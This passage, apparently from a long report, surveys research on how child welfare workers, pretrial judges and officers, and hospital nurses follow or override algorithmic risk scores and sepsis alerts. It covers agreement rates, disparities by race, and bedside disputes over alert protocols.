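Children and parents are not necessarily better off when workers decide first. Bosk cites a study in which child welfare workers given identical facts agreed on what to do only 25% of the time. Some of the workers Bosk interviewed used their discretion to prevent what looked like senseless outcomes, but she described other decisions to act outside policy as "simply quite terrifying".

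*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams screened 207 reports without the family present. Teams with access to the scoring tool were told to discuss each report before looking at its score, which came from administrative records. When the score surprised them, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to old history. High scores changed only two decisions, both towards further action by the agency. Because the teams could not change the score's inputs, they had to disagree with it openly, so researchers could see overrides that a caseworker's form would have concealed.

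### Scores that workers can raise but not lower

The state that Bosk studied allowed workers to raise a risk level they thought too low, but not to lower one they thought too high. Allegheny's high-risk default is lopsided in the same direction. Other places chose differently. *The Goldilocks Problem* (2020) compares two states with different policies for when a worker disagrees with the score.

One of the workers who felt bound by the score, whom Bosk calls Jade, described investigating a mother of four who worked with children. The mother gained points because she had suffered abuse as a child, her husband had beaten her, and one of her children had serious mental health problems. Jade wanted to offer the family services without confirming the allegation. But the score was high, so Jade put the mother on the registry, which endangered the mother's job.

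Another worker, Angela, handled the case of a father who had hit his child and left a bruise. She thought he posed little further risk and completed a separate assessment for him, but his new wife's history with the agency still produced a high score, and he too went on the registry.

In both documented cases, the worker's judgment conflicted with the score, and the worker sided with the tool. Presumably neither parent wanted to be on the registry, but Bosk does not record what they asked for. Researchers have documented the parent's request, the score and the outcome together in very few cases.

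Some parents' objections may even have raised their scores. One item on the form asked whether the main caregiver viewed the incident less seriously than the department did, and Jade said that refusing to cooperate with services also counted. So a mother who says a report is exaggerated and asks the worker to close the case may raise her own risk score. One argument for such items is that a parent who dismisses a real injury may be more likely to let it happen again. But the worker has to distinguish denial from a justified complaint, and the form records both the same way.

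Even workers who accepted the score could work around it. Keisha told Bosk she completed every risk assessment with great care. At one home she visited, rubbish was stacked five feet high and two children, who she said both had disabilities, slept on a couch. She believed she should have confirmed neglect but feared the children would have nowhere to go. With her supervisor's permission, she kept the investigation open for about six months instead of the usual 30 days. She got a dumpster and helped the mother clear the house, and she never confirmed the allegation.

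Keisha changed the conditions in the home instead of the answers on the form. The mother got a cleaner house and kept her children, but the children spent months in a home that Keisha herself considered neglectful. Other workers used the investigation period to separate children from their families through informal safety plans before reaching a finding. A study that began with the completed risk forms would miss both kinds of decision.

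### Language models and case notes

Studies of language models in child welfare have so far focused on written records. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that worried it was keeping some families involved longer than necessary. They used Llama 3.1, a language model that could run locally to protect confidential data, to identify case notes relevant to the goals in a family's service plan. They also used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by theme.

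The tools could flag progress towards a goal or a departure from the plan, which might prompt a worker to close a case sooner. They missed developments that called for a social worker's judgment, where staff would most want help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. Caseworkers did not use the model while with families, so the study cannot show whether they would follow its suggestions over a parent's objection.

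The service plans could help researchers study such disputes, because caseworkers write them with family members and record the agreed goals and timetable. But a parent may accept a goal just to get the case closed. A model given the caseworker's notes would also have only the caseworker's account of the parent's views, and the caseworker could influence its output by choosing what to include.

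## Pretrial release: judges and court officers who override in one direction

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Nearly every defendant wants to go home, so researchers can mostly assume what the defendant wants, which they can't do with parents and children in a welfare case. A recommendation to release is favourable and a recommendation to detain is adverse. Since the tools recommend release for most defendants, overriding them would in most cases mean going against the defendant's wishes.

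### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The tool that Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013 was simple enough to work out by hand. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces its twelve yes-or-no questions. Kentucky treated 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and the judge heard only the level. Suppose a woman has no verified local address (2 points), no verified means of support (1 point), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2 points) and a missed court date in that earlier case (2 points). Her total of 7 makes her moderate risk. If she had another case pending, she would get 7 more points and become high risk.

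Choosing the risk score at which a recommendation changes is a policy decision. Kentucky's legislature made it in June 2011, with a law recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Such defendants made up about 90% of cases, but judges had been forgoing money bail in only 32%. Albright (2025) notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a threshold matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

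New York City's tool uses seven factors to score a defendant's likelihood of attending court, from 0 to 25. It then recommends release on recognizance (without bail or supervision), recommends against it, or recommends that the judge consider all options. A defendant facing a violent felony charge needs a better score for a release recommendation, although people released on such charges are more likely than others to return to court.

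According to the research organisation MDRC, New Jersey officials use the score twice. A police officer consults it when deciding whether to seek a warrant that would put the person in jail, and a judge consults it at the first court appearance. The state combines the score with its statutes and policies to produce the recommendation.

### Where defendants can ask for release

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed the defendant, calculated the score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge set bail within a few minutes. The defendant was not part of the conversation, so the judge could learn the defendant's wishes only from the officer.

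Defendants had little more influence in the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Judges there generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report containing the scores. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail to hear the decision. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, the judge typically asked no questions, and the prosecutor almost never attended.

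New York gives the assessment to the judge, the prosecution and the defence before the first hearing. Both lawyers can argue about release, so a defence lawyer can cite a favourable score. Robson (2024) describes legal advocates in New Jersey doing this for their clients even though they oppose the scoring system.

The defendant may still hear little about the score, and a defendant who never hears it can hardly point out a mistake in it. Rengifo (2021), in *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, used observations of 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts after the state had almost eliminated money bail. Judges cut the expected review short in some way in 39% of the hearings. The observers checked, for example, whether the judge openly told the defendant the risk score and release conditions. Older defendants and most Latino defendants received a more limited review.

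### Judges who reject a recommendation to release

In the largest recent count of judges' decisions, *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) compared the tool's recommendations with New York judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants. Whether judges agreed depended heavily on the charge and the tool's recommendation.

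| Charge | Judges agreed when the tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges agreed when the tool recommended against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 75% |

In violent felony cases, judges overrode 70% of the recommendations that favoured the defendant and 4% of those that did not. When the tool recommended release on recognizance in these cases, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. In nearly all the other overrides, they ordered supervised release, which lets the defendant go home under conditions.

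These judges may not have been reacting to the tool. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether a judge had looked at the recommendation. Judges were much stricter than the tool, releasing only a quarter of all violent felony defendants on recognizance, so they would have agreed with most of its adverse recommendations and few of its favourable ones even if they had never opened the assessment. The figures are therefore good evidence that a favourable recommendation often fails to help a defendant, but weaker evidence that judges considered it and rejected it.

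When the tool recommended releasing violent felony defendants on recognizance, judges did so for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The tool had recommended it for nearly equal shares of each group. After adjusting for criminal history, housing and other factors, Goh and colleagues still found a 9-point gap between Black and white defendants. They attribute much of the original 17-point gap to judges counting some facts twice. An old warrant or an unstable address had already lowered the defendant's score, and judges then held it against the defendant again.

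The judges have a possible defense in New York law. They may set bail only to secure a defendant's return to court, not because they think the defendant is dangerous. But the statute also tells them to consider a list of factors, including any history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm, some of which may have nothing to do with court attendance. In violent felony cases involving weapons, judges followed 11% of recommendations for release on recognizance, compared with 48% in assault cases. Some of these judges may have been following the list at the expense of the law's stated purpose.

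Judges might also have spotted defendants who were likely to disappear. According to a separate validation study that Goh and colleagues cite, 90% of the people who were recommended by the tool for release on recognizance and were free before trial attended every court date. That rate is reassuring about the tool, but it does not show how the people in jail would have behaved, because judges had chosen whom to hold.

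Comparing strict and lenient judges helps with this problem. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. If the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, the stricter judges were jailing many more people without reducing recidivism.

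About half of the variation between judges was related to characteristics RAND could observe, such as a judge's age, previous occupation and area. The rest was unexplained. Area also mattered in New York, where judges in the Bronx followed 72% of the recommendations for release on recognizance in nonviolent felony cases, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed about 40%. A defendant's chance of benefiting from the same recommendation therefore depended a good deal on where the police made the arrest.

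A pretrial risk assessment tool did little to shorten detention or increase release without financial conditions in a large county in the southeastern United States. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, attribute this largely to judges, who frequently replaced the tool's recommendation with a more punitive decision. They often added a financial condition, particularly for Black and Latino defendants. These departures were also associated with more pretrial failure, which suggests that judges were not catching risks the tool had missed.

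Some of the pressure on judges to override the tool comes from prosecutors. In the New Jersey hearings, prosecutors asked for a departure from the recommended level of monitoring in 16% of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, generally by increasing supervision.

Results like these have divided supporters of bail reform. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that once promoted risk tools, called for their abolition in 2020, describing their predictions as "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, reply that judges will estimate risk with or without a tool, and do it worse without one. They blame disappointing results partly on judges who are unwilling to release people whatever their score. The evidence from New York and the southeastern county supports them on the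 direction of the overrides, but it does not settle whether a reform that depends on those judges was a good idea.

### Testing whether judges know better than the algorithm

A judge who overrides a recommendation may know something that isn't in the algorithm's data. Angelova and colleagues tested this with 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in 16% of cases.

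Judges here overrode recommendations in both directions, rejecting 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Release recommendations were much more common, so the two kinds of override made up similar shares of all cases, roughly 9% and 10%. This is the clearest exception to the pattern in New York. Judges in all of these studies use their discretion often, and in several places, though not all, they use it mostly against defendants.

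Differences in counting make the city look somewhat more lenient than New York. Angelova and colleagues counted anyone who got out before trial as released, including those who paid money bail, while Goh and colleagues counted bail as a departure from a recommendation to release. The mid-Atlantic algorithm never recommended money bail, yet 37% of released defendants had been given financial conditions at their first hearing. Many of those decisions would have counted as harsh overrides in New York.

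To find out whether the overrides were accurate, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from strictness, since a judge can disagree with the city's threshold and still be good at telling who is risky. The measure is

*difference = M(judge) − M(algorithm)*

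where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. A positive difference means that the judge's choices were less accurate than the algorithm's.

Court records show *M(judge)* but not *M(algorithm)*, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody observed what those people would have done. The researchers estimated *M(algorithm)* in three steps.

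1. They took all the defendants at or below a given risk score. The court's shift system assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw comparable people.
2. For each judge, they plotted the share of these defendants released against the share of those released who then committed misconduct. They fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The value at that point estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone at or below the score had gone free.
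3. They repeated this for other scores and joined the results, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at any release rate found among the judges.

For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%. For all defendants, it was 14.7%.

Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

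Among the people the judges released, the actual misconduct rate was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if the city had released everyone. The people in jail were therefore less risky on average than those released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more missed court dates and arrests in total, because more people would have been out of jail.

The estimate that most judges did worse than chance is much less certain than the estimate that most did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 14 percentage points rather than 6. Both depend on extending a line to a point that few judges reached. When the researchers more cautiously extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were also similar when they counted only new arrests, or only arrests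 for violent crimes, so the judges were probably not accepting more missed court dates to prevent something more serious.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city could reduce misconduct by automating its release decisions. The judges read a report, and the algorithm had much of the same information. But the judges usually decided before hearing from the defendant or either lawyer, so the study cannot show how well they would have done after listening.

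### What the less accurate judges got wrong

The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did. They were spread across the range of release rates and resembled their colleagues in experience and politics. Past police work was the only background characteristic that predicted accuracy, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more accurate group.

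Both groups also used the facts available to the algorithm, such as prior arrests, in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Less accurate judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived outside the state, though neither fact was strongly related to risk. They were easier on defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed aggravating factors, even though both predicted misconduct. In a survey, the less accurate judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and the ability to pay.

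The less accurate judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail from defendants of equal risk, and they performed particularly badly when they did. Release on bail depends on what a defendant can afford, so a risky defendant with savings may go home while a safe one without savings stays in jail. The more accurate judges more often required supervision, drug treatment or no contact with a victim.

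Less accurate judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial, they released about 6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants who came before them over the next four shifts. The more accurate judges barely changed their release rates. Usually, the judge hearing the violent crime case had not made the earlier decision to release that defendant.

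Angelova and colleagues treat this reaction as a failure to filter out noise. Albright suggests another explanation, that a shocking crime draws attention to lenient judges and makes a mistaken release more damaging for them. If so, some of these judges were weighing the risk to themselves instead of predicting the defendant's behaviour. Training might help judges who misread risk, but it would do little for those who expect to be blamed for a mistaken release.

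### Recommendations as cover for judges

Kentucky's 2011 law let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the law took effect, and the state didn't change how it calculated that level. The law added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants with low or moderate levels, but no recommendation for those with high levels. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to say a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk".

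Albright compared how decisions changed for the two groups. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions without money bail rose by about 50%. Near the boundary, where a defendant with 13 points got the recommendation and one with 14 did not, the increase was around 40%. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in the boundary cases to the recommendation itself.

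Another check was limited to people facing misdemeanour charges who had none of the tool's risk factors. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label, yet the share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues, using a formal model, that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. An earlier version of Albright's paper adds that a visible mistake harms a judge more if the judge departed from the recommendation. The results fit this explanation well, but they don't prove it. Some judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give even a short reason for disagreeing.

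Even with the cover of a recommendation against money bail, judges still required it for roughly half of these defendants. The share who avoided it rose by half, from about a third. According to Albright's slides on the research, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same level of risk. New York's judges show the same tendency a decade later, under a different tool.

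People who cannot pay money bail can be kept in jail. In a 2018 Kentucky case that McKay describes, a judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

But waiving money bail does not always free someone who would have stayed in jail, because many defendants would have paid. This may help explain why other research on Kentucky's law is less encouraging. Riley, whose interviews with court officers appear below, lists Megan Stevenson's early evaluation of the law (2018) among the studies that found little effect on jail populations, and also cites it as evidence that such gains tend to fade, sometimes within months. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, even though the tools recommended less incarceration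 for many defendants. It also reports that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

Judges can also side with the tool against the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. They apparently followed the tool more often because releasing a high-risk defendant was most dangerous to them when voters were watching.

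*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges interviewed in four large criminal courts used the scores more selectively, citing them to justify punitive decisions when under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. If judges cite a high score when it supports detention and ignore a low one, the tool can make strict decisions look more objective without making lenient ones more common. This resembles selective adherence, though here judges' use of the scores depends on their need for a justification as well as any belief about the defendant.

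### Overrides before the case reaches the judge

Many overrides happen outside the courtroom. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, first in 11 states and then in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most were pretrial officers or their supervisors, who prepare the reports that judges read. The court expects these officers to look after defendants' welfare and to report their misconduct, which puts them in much the same bind Lipsky described for social workers.

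Virginia lets an officer replace the tool's recommendation with a staff recommendation, as long as the officer explains why in writing. State guidelines say officers should not do this in more than 15% of cases. Some officers never did, because they believed the tool worked best untouched. Those who did gave various reasons, and many of the examples led towards detention.

One officer would not recommend release for a homeless person who used heroin every day, fearing that the person would go on using and end up back in jail or dead. The tool measures the risk of missing court or a new arrest, so it doesn't account for the danger to the defendant's life. The officer was trying to protect the defendant by overriding a recommendation the defendant would probably have welcomed. Another officer might recommend release with drug counselling for the same person.

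Other officers were protecting themselves. One recommended against bond for people accused of child sex offences because of "the optics of the charge", while acknowledging that they often had no criminal record. Another preferred to recommend detention in rape cases and leave any release to the judge, so that a later crime could not "come back on pretrial". When the judge then defers to the officer's report, each can treat the other as responsible. One agency printed a disclaimer on its reports stating that the tool's recommendations did not reflect staff opinions.

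Angelova and colleagues provide the best figures on the direction of these overrides. In the city they studied, officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. Officers needed a supervisor's approval, but that did not make the overrides more balanced. The judge read the officer's and the algorithm's recommendations in the same report.

Officers can also change a recommendation by changing the answers that produce it, much as Wisconsin's caseworkers did. In one Virginia agency, an officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30 and excluded odd jobs. Another officer described altering the answers on employment and drug history in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping a more favourable result if it seemed legitimate. This is one of the few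 ways officers' discretion clearly worked in a defendant's favour.

Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, so some defendants never get a score. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes avoided arranging an interview by reporting that the defendant had declined. A public defender told Riley that prosecutors and judges could then use the missing interview against the client. The defendant looks uncooperative and loses a recommendation that would probably have been favourable.

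Riley classifies overrides along four dimensions:

- **Formality** is how far rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour.
- **Traceability** is whether it leaves a record, and whether that record identifies the officer.
- **Observability** is who can see it, such as the judge or the public.
- **Enforceability** is whether it breaks an explicit rule.

An officer's written override in Virginia is formal, traceable and visible to the judge. Altering an answer about employment is informal and may leave no sign that the officer considered a different one. Written comments on a defendant's circumstances fall between the two, because officers can use them to influence a judge but they don't count towards the 15% limit. The classification deliberately leaves out whether an override helps or harms the defendant, since of two officers with the same motive, one may help defendants while another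 harms them.

Tighter rules may only move discretion elsewhere. Kentucky now calculates scores in state-run call centres, with a tool that needs no interview, so a local officer has less chance to adjust the answers. But officers there still write reports on a defendant's finances, past conduct and drug use, and they can choose details that make release or detention seem more sensible. If a judge detains someone the tool recommended for release, the court's data will show an override by the judge, even when the officer's report persuaded the judge.

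## Hospital nurses: sepsis alerts and fall-risk scores

A hospital nurse, like a pretrial officer, works between a score and someone with more authority, in this case a physician. But most patients, unlike defendants facing detention, want what the software is meant to provide, which is prompt treatment if they are seriously ill. The person who disagrees with a sepsis alert is usually the nurse, and few accounts record what the patient wanted. Fall-risk scores differ because they often lead to a rule the patient dislikes, such as staying in bed.

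Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other conditions, so hospitals use software to look for sepsis. The most widely used product in the United States comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's product by August 2025.

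### From vital signs to treatment

Much of the data comes from nurses, who measure and record each patient's temperature, pulse, blood pressure and breathing. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise gives the example of a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. Only the last reading would set off an ordinary alarm. A model can follow the trend and combine it with a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

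Epic's model turns such data into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, only 13% of flagged patients in Michigan and 25% at Emory went on to develop sepsis. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases.

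Who receives a sepsis alert varies by hospital. At the University of California San Diego, it goes to emergency nurses, who can pass it on to physicians, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024). Many hospitals also have a sepsis protocol, with standard steps that may include blood tests, intravenous fluids and antibiotics. Some hospitals let nurses start some of these steps before a physician has seen the patient.

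In the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins University, the nurse and the physician have separate sections of the same screen. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that the physician or another qualified provider can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Only these providers can order treatment in TREWS.

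Several people can therefore stop the sequence, but it costs some of them much more than others.

| Who | How they can stop it | What it may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Raise the threshold or silence repeat alerts | More missed cases |
| Bedside nurse | Question the protocol, call a physician, or refuse to carry out a step | Time, a conflict with a superior, possibly discipline |
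| Physician | Dismiss the alert or order different treatment | Responsibility if the patient does have sepsis |
| Patient | Refuse the test or treatment | The danger of an untreated infection |

### A blood draw in California

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an account summarised in *Nurses vs. AI* (Becker's Hospital Review), that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol when the system flagged a patient. She could override it only with a physician's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong.

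Beebe drew the blood, although this put the patient at risk of infection and might add to his bill. The test came back negative. She described "moral distress" at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it.

UC Davis disputed her description of the rules. It said that protocols such as drawing blood after an alert were recommended but not required, and that nurses were not disciplined for an override unless it was blatantly against standards of care. It said a nurse who disagreed should use clinical judgment and contact the physician, so even in the hospital's account the nurse does not decide alone. Both sides may be describing the rules honestly, since staff can treat a written recommendation as an order if they expect trouble for ignoring it.

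The negative test doesn't prove that drawing blood was a mistake. If only one in four flagged patients has sepsis, most tests will be negative, and a hospital may still reasonably decide to test every flagged patient. Leukaemia complicates the judgment because it can distort the blood counts that warning systems use, but it also makes patients more vulnerable to infection.

### A refusal in Nevada

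Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, had a similar disagreement and refused the charge nurse's order. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

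When Hart examined her, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not get rid of extra fluid, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard their heated argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart believes this prevented a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. The AI Incident Database (2026), a catalogue of reported AI failures, had no date for the episode and listed it under the day the article appeared.

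The sepsis alert may well have been correct; nothing in Hart's account suggests that the woman didn't have sepsis. He objected to the fluids, which the protocol called for. If the physician had confirmed sepsis and ordered dopamine, a log of alerts and diagnoses would have shown agreement, even though Hart and the physician had overridden the treatment the alert triggered.

Nurses gave both of these accounts to journalists, and two cases can't show how often such things happen. In each, a nurse's clinical judgment conflicted with the alert. Neither account describes a patient disputing the tool, or mentions what the patient wanted or whether anyone asked.

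A survey by National Nurses United, a union that campaigns for limits on hospital AI, suggests that other nurses have felt similar pressure. Of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Among those nurses, 17% said they could override the system, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The question covers staffing software as well as clinical alerts. Nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages may not hold for American nurses in general.

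### Most alerts do not lead to a diagnosis

Hospital records show that staff often reject alerts. Henry and colleagues report that the TREWS sepsis system produced 31,591 alerts during 469,419 visits at five hospitals. Clinicians entered evaluations for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. TREWS is one of the better-received systems. With most others, users reportedly respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, or hospitals need dedicated staff to handle them.

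Nurses reject alerts even more often where the hospital gives them a formal way to do it. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where each automated alert called for a second check by the bedside nurse. If the check scored high enough, the team gathered at the bedside. Nurses completed 503 checks in one group of patients, and 8% were positive. In another group, 12 of 532 checks were positive, or about 2%. Staff did not complete a check for over 40% of the alerts, so some of those alerts may have gone unexamined.

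Given the tools' accuracy, some of this disagreement is expected. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested Epic's second version and found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. When it counted every score above the threshold, rather than each patient once, it found about 24 false alerts for every true one.

False alarms take up time even when nobody believes them. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told National Nurses United (2024) that following up on false alerts could take close to an hour. Mitchell has to call the attending physician, and then both write a report. Beebe said in the same magazine that the system at her hospital also missed patients who were ill: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off."

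The clinicians who used TREWS were happier with their tool. Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed hospital, who described it as a second pair of eyes and said they would rely on their own judgment if they disagreed with it. None of them fully understood how it worked, but that did not seem to bother them. They had been able to question its designers and adjust its sensitivity, and after their feedback the developers delayed alerts until the patient had signs of organ trouble that a clinician could check. Several still worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, or that regulators would use such systems to impose standard treatment on patients who didn't need it.

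### How frequent dismissal can coexist with compulsion

The high dismissal rates are consistent with Beebe's account because they mostly describe physicians, who had the authority to dismiss an alert. Her complaint concerned a step that a nurse had to carry out first.

Suppose a hospital's protocol tells nurses to draw blood within an hour of every alert unless a physician cancels it. Physicians eventually dismiss 620 of 1,000 alerts, roughly the share that clinicians left unconfirmed in TREWS, and they dismiss half of those within the hour. Nurses will then draw blood from the 380 patients whose alerts a physician confirms and from 310 whose alerts a physician later rejects. The hospital's records will show that staff overrode 62% of alerts, but also that nurses never skipped a blood draw on their own authority.

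The example is hypothetical, and Henry and colleagues do not describe such a rule at the TREWS hospitals. But such delays are realistic, since clinicians there evaluated only 53% of alerts within one hour and 73% within three.

A hospital can also require staff to respond to an alert even if they doubt it. Under an earlier warning system at the hospitals covered by *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, teams had to meet and discuss a patient within a short time, even if the alert contradicted the clinician's impression. They could call it a false alarm only after the meeting.

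So a low rate of agreement doesn't show that a bedside nurse is free to disagree. A better test would be to count how many of the required steps nurses carried out for alerts they thought were wrong. Neither the TREWS figures nor the validation studies of Epic's model include that count.

### Whether responding to alerts helps patients

If alerts save lives, a nurse who follows one despite doubts may be doing what is best for the patient. The largest randomised test is the SCREEN trial, which ran on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia from 2019 to 2021. It used a simple rule instead of machine learning: an alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours (fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state). According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the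 charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

At first the software ran on every ward without showing alerts. The researchers then switched on visible alerts for a few wards at a time, in random order, until all had them. A summary by Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with alerts, and 3.1% on wards without. After adjustment for differences between wards and changes over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. Some adjustment was necessary because the pandemic changed the mix of patients during the trial, but the estimated benefit depends heavily on whether the adjustment was correct.

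Nurses acknowledged 73% of visible alerts, and physicians 72%. Yet only 14% of patients with visible alerts received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 7% of similar patients whose alerts were hidden. Acknowledging an alert often did not lead to the full treatment, though it seems to have made some treatments more common.

More patients on the wards with visible alerts also began dialysis or similar kidney treatment, with the odds about 20% higher after adjustment. The trial cannot show that fluids, which Hart feared, were the cause, and it left patients already on dialysis out of that count. Bowel infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on, were also more common on those wards.

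The best-known result for TREWS comes from Adams and colleagues (2022), who studied 590,736 patients. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. The comparison was not randomised. A ward that responds quickly may also have more staff or better doctors, so its patients might have done better even without the software.

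*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that the death rate among sepsis patients at UC San Diego fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospital introduced alerts for emergency nurses. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements at the hospital could explain some or all of the drop. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial at a Thai hospital in which the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%.

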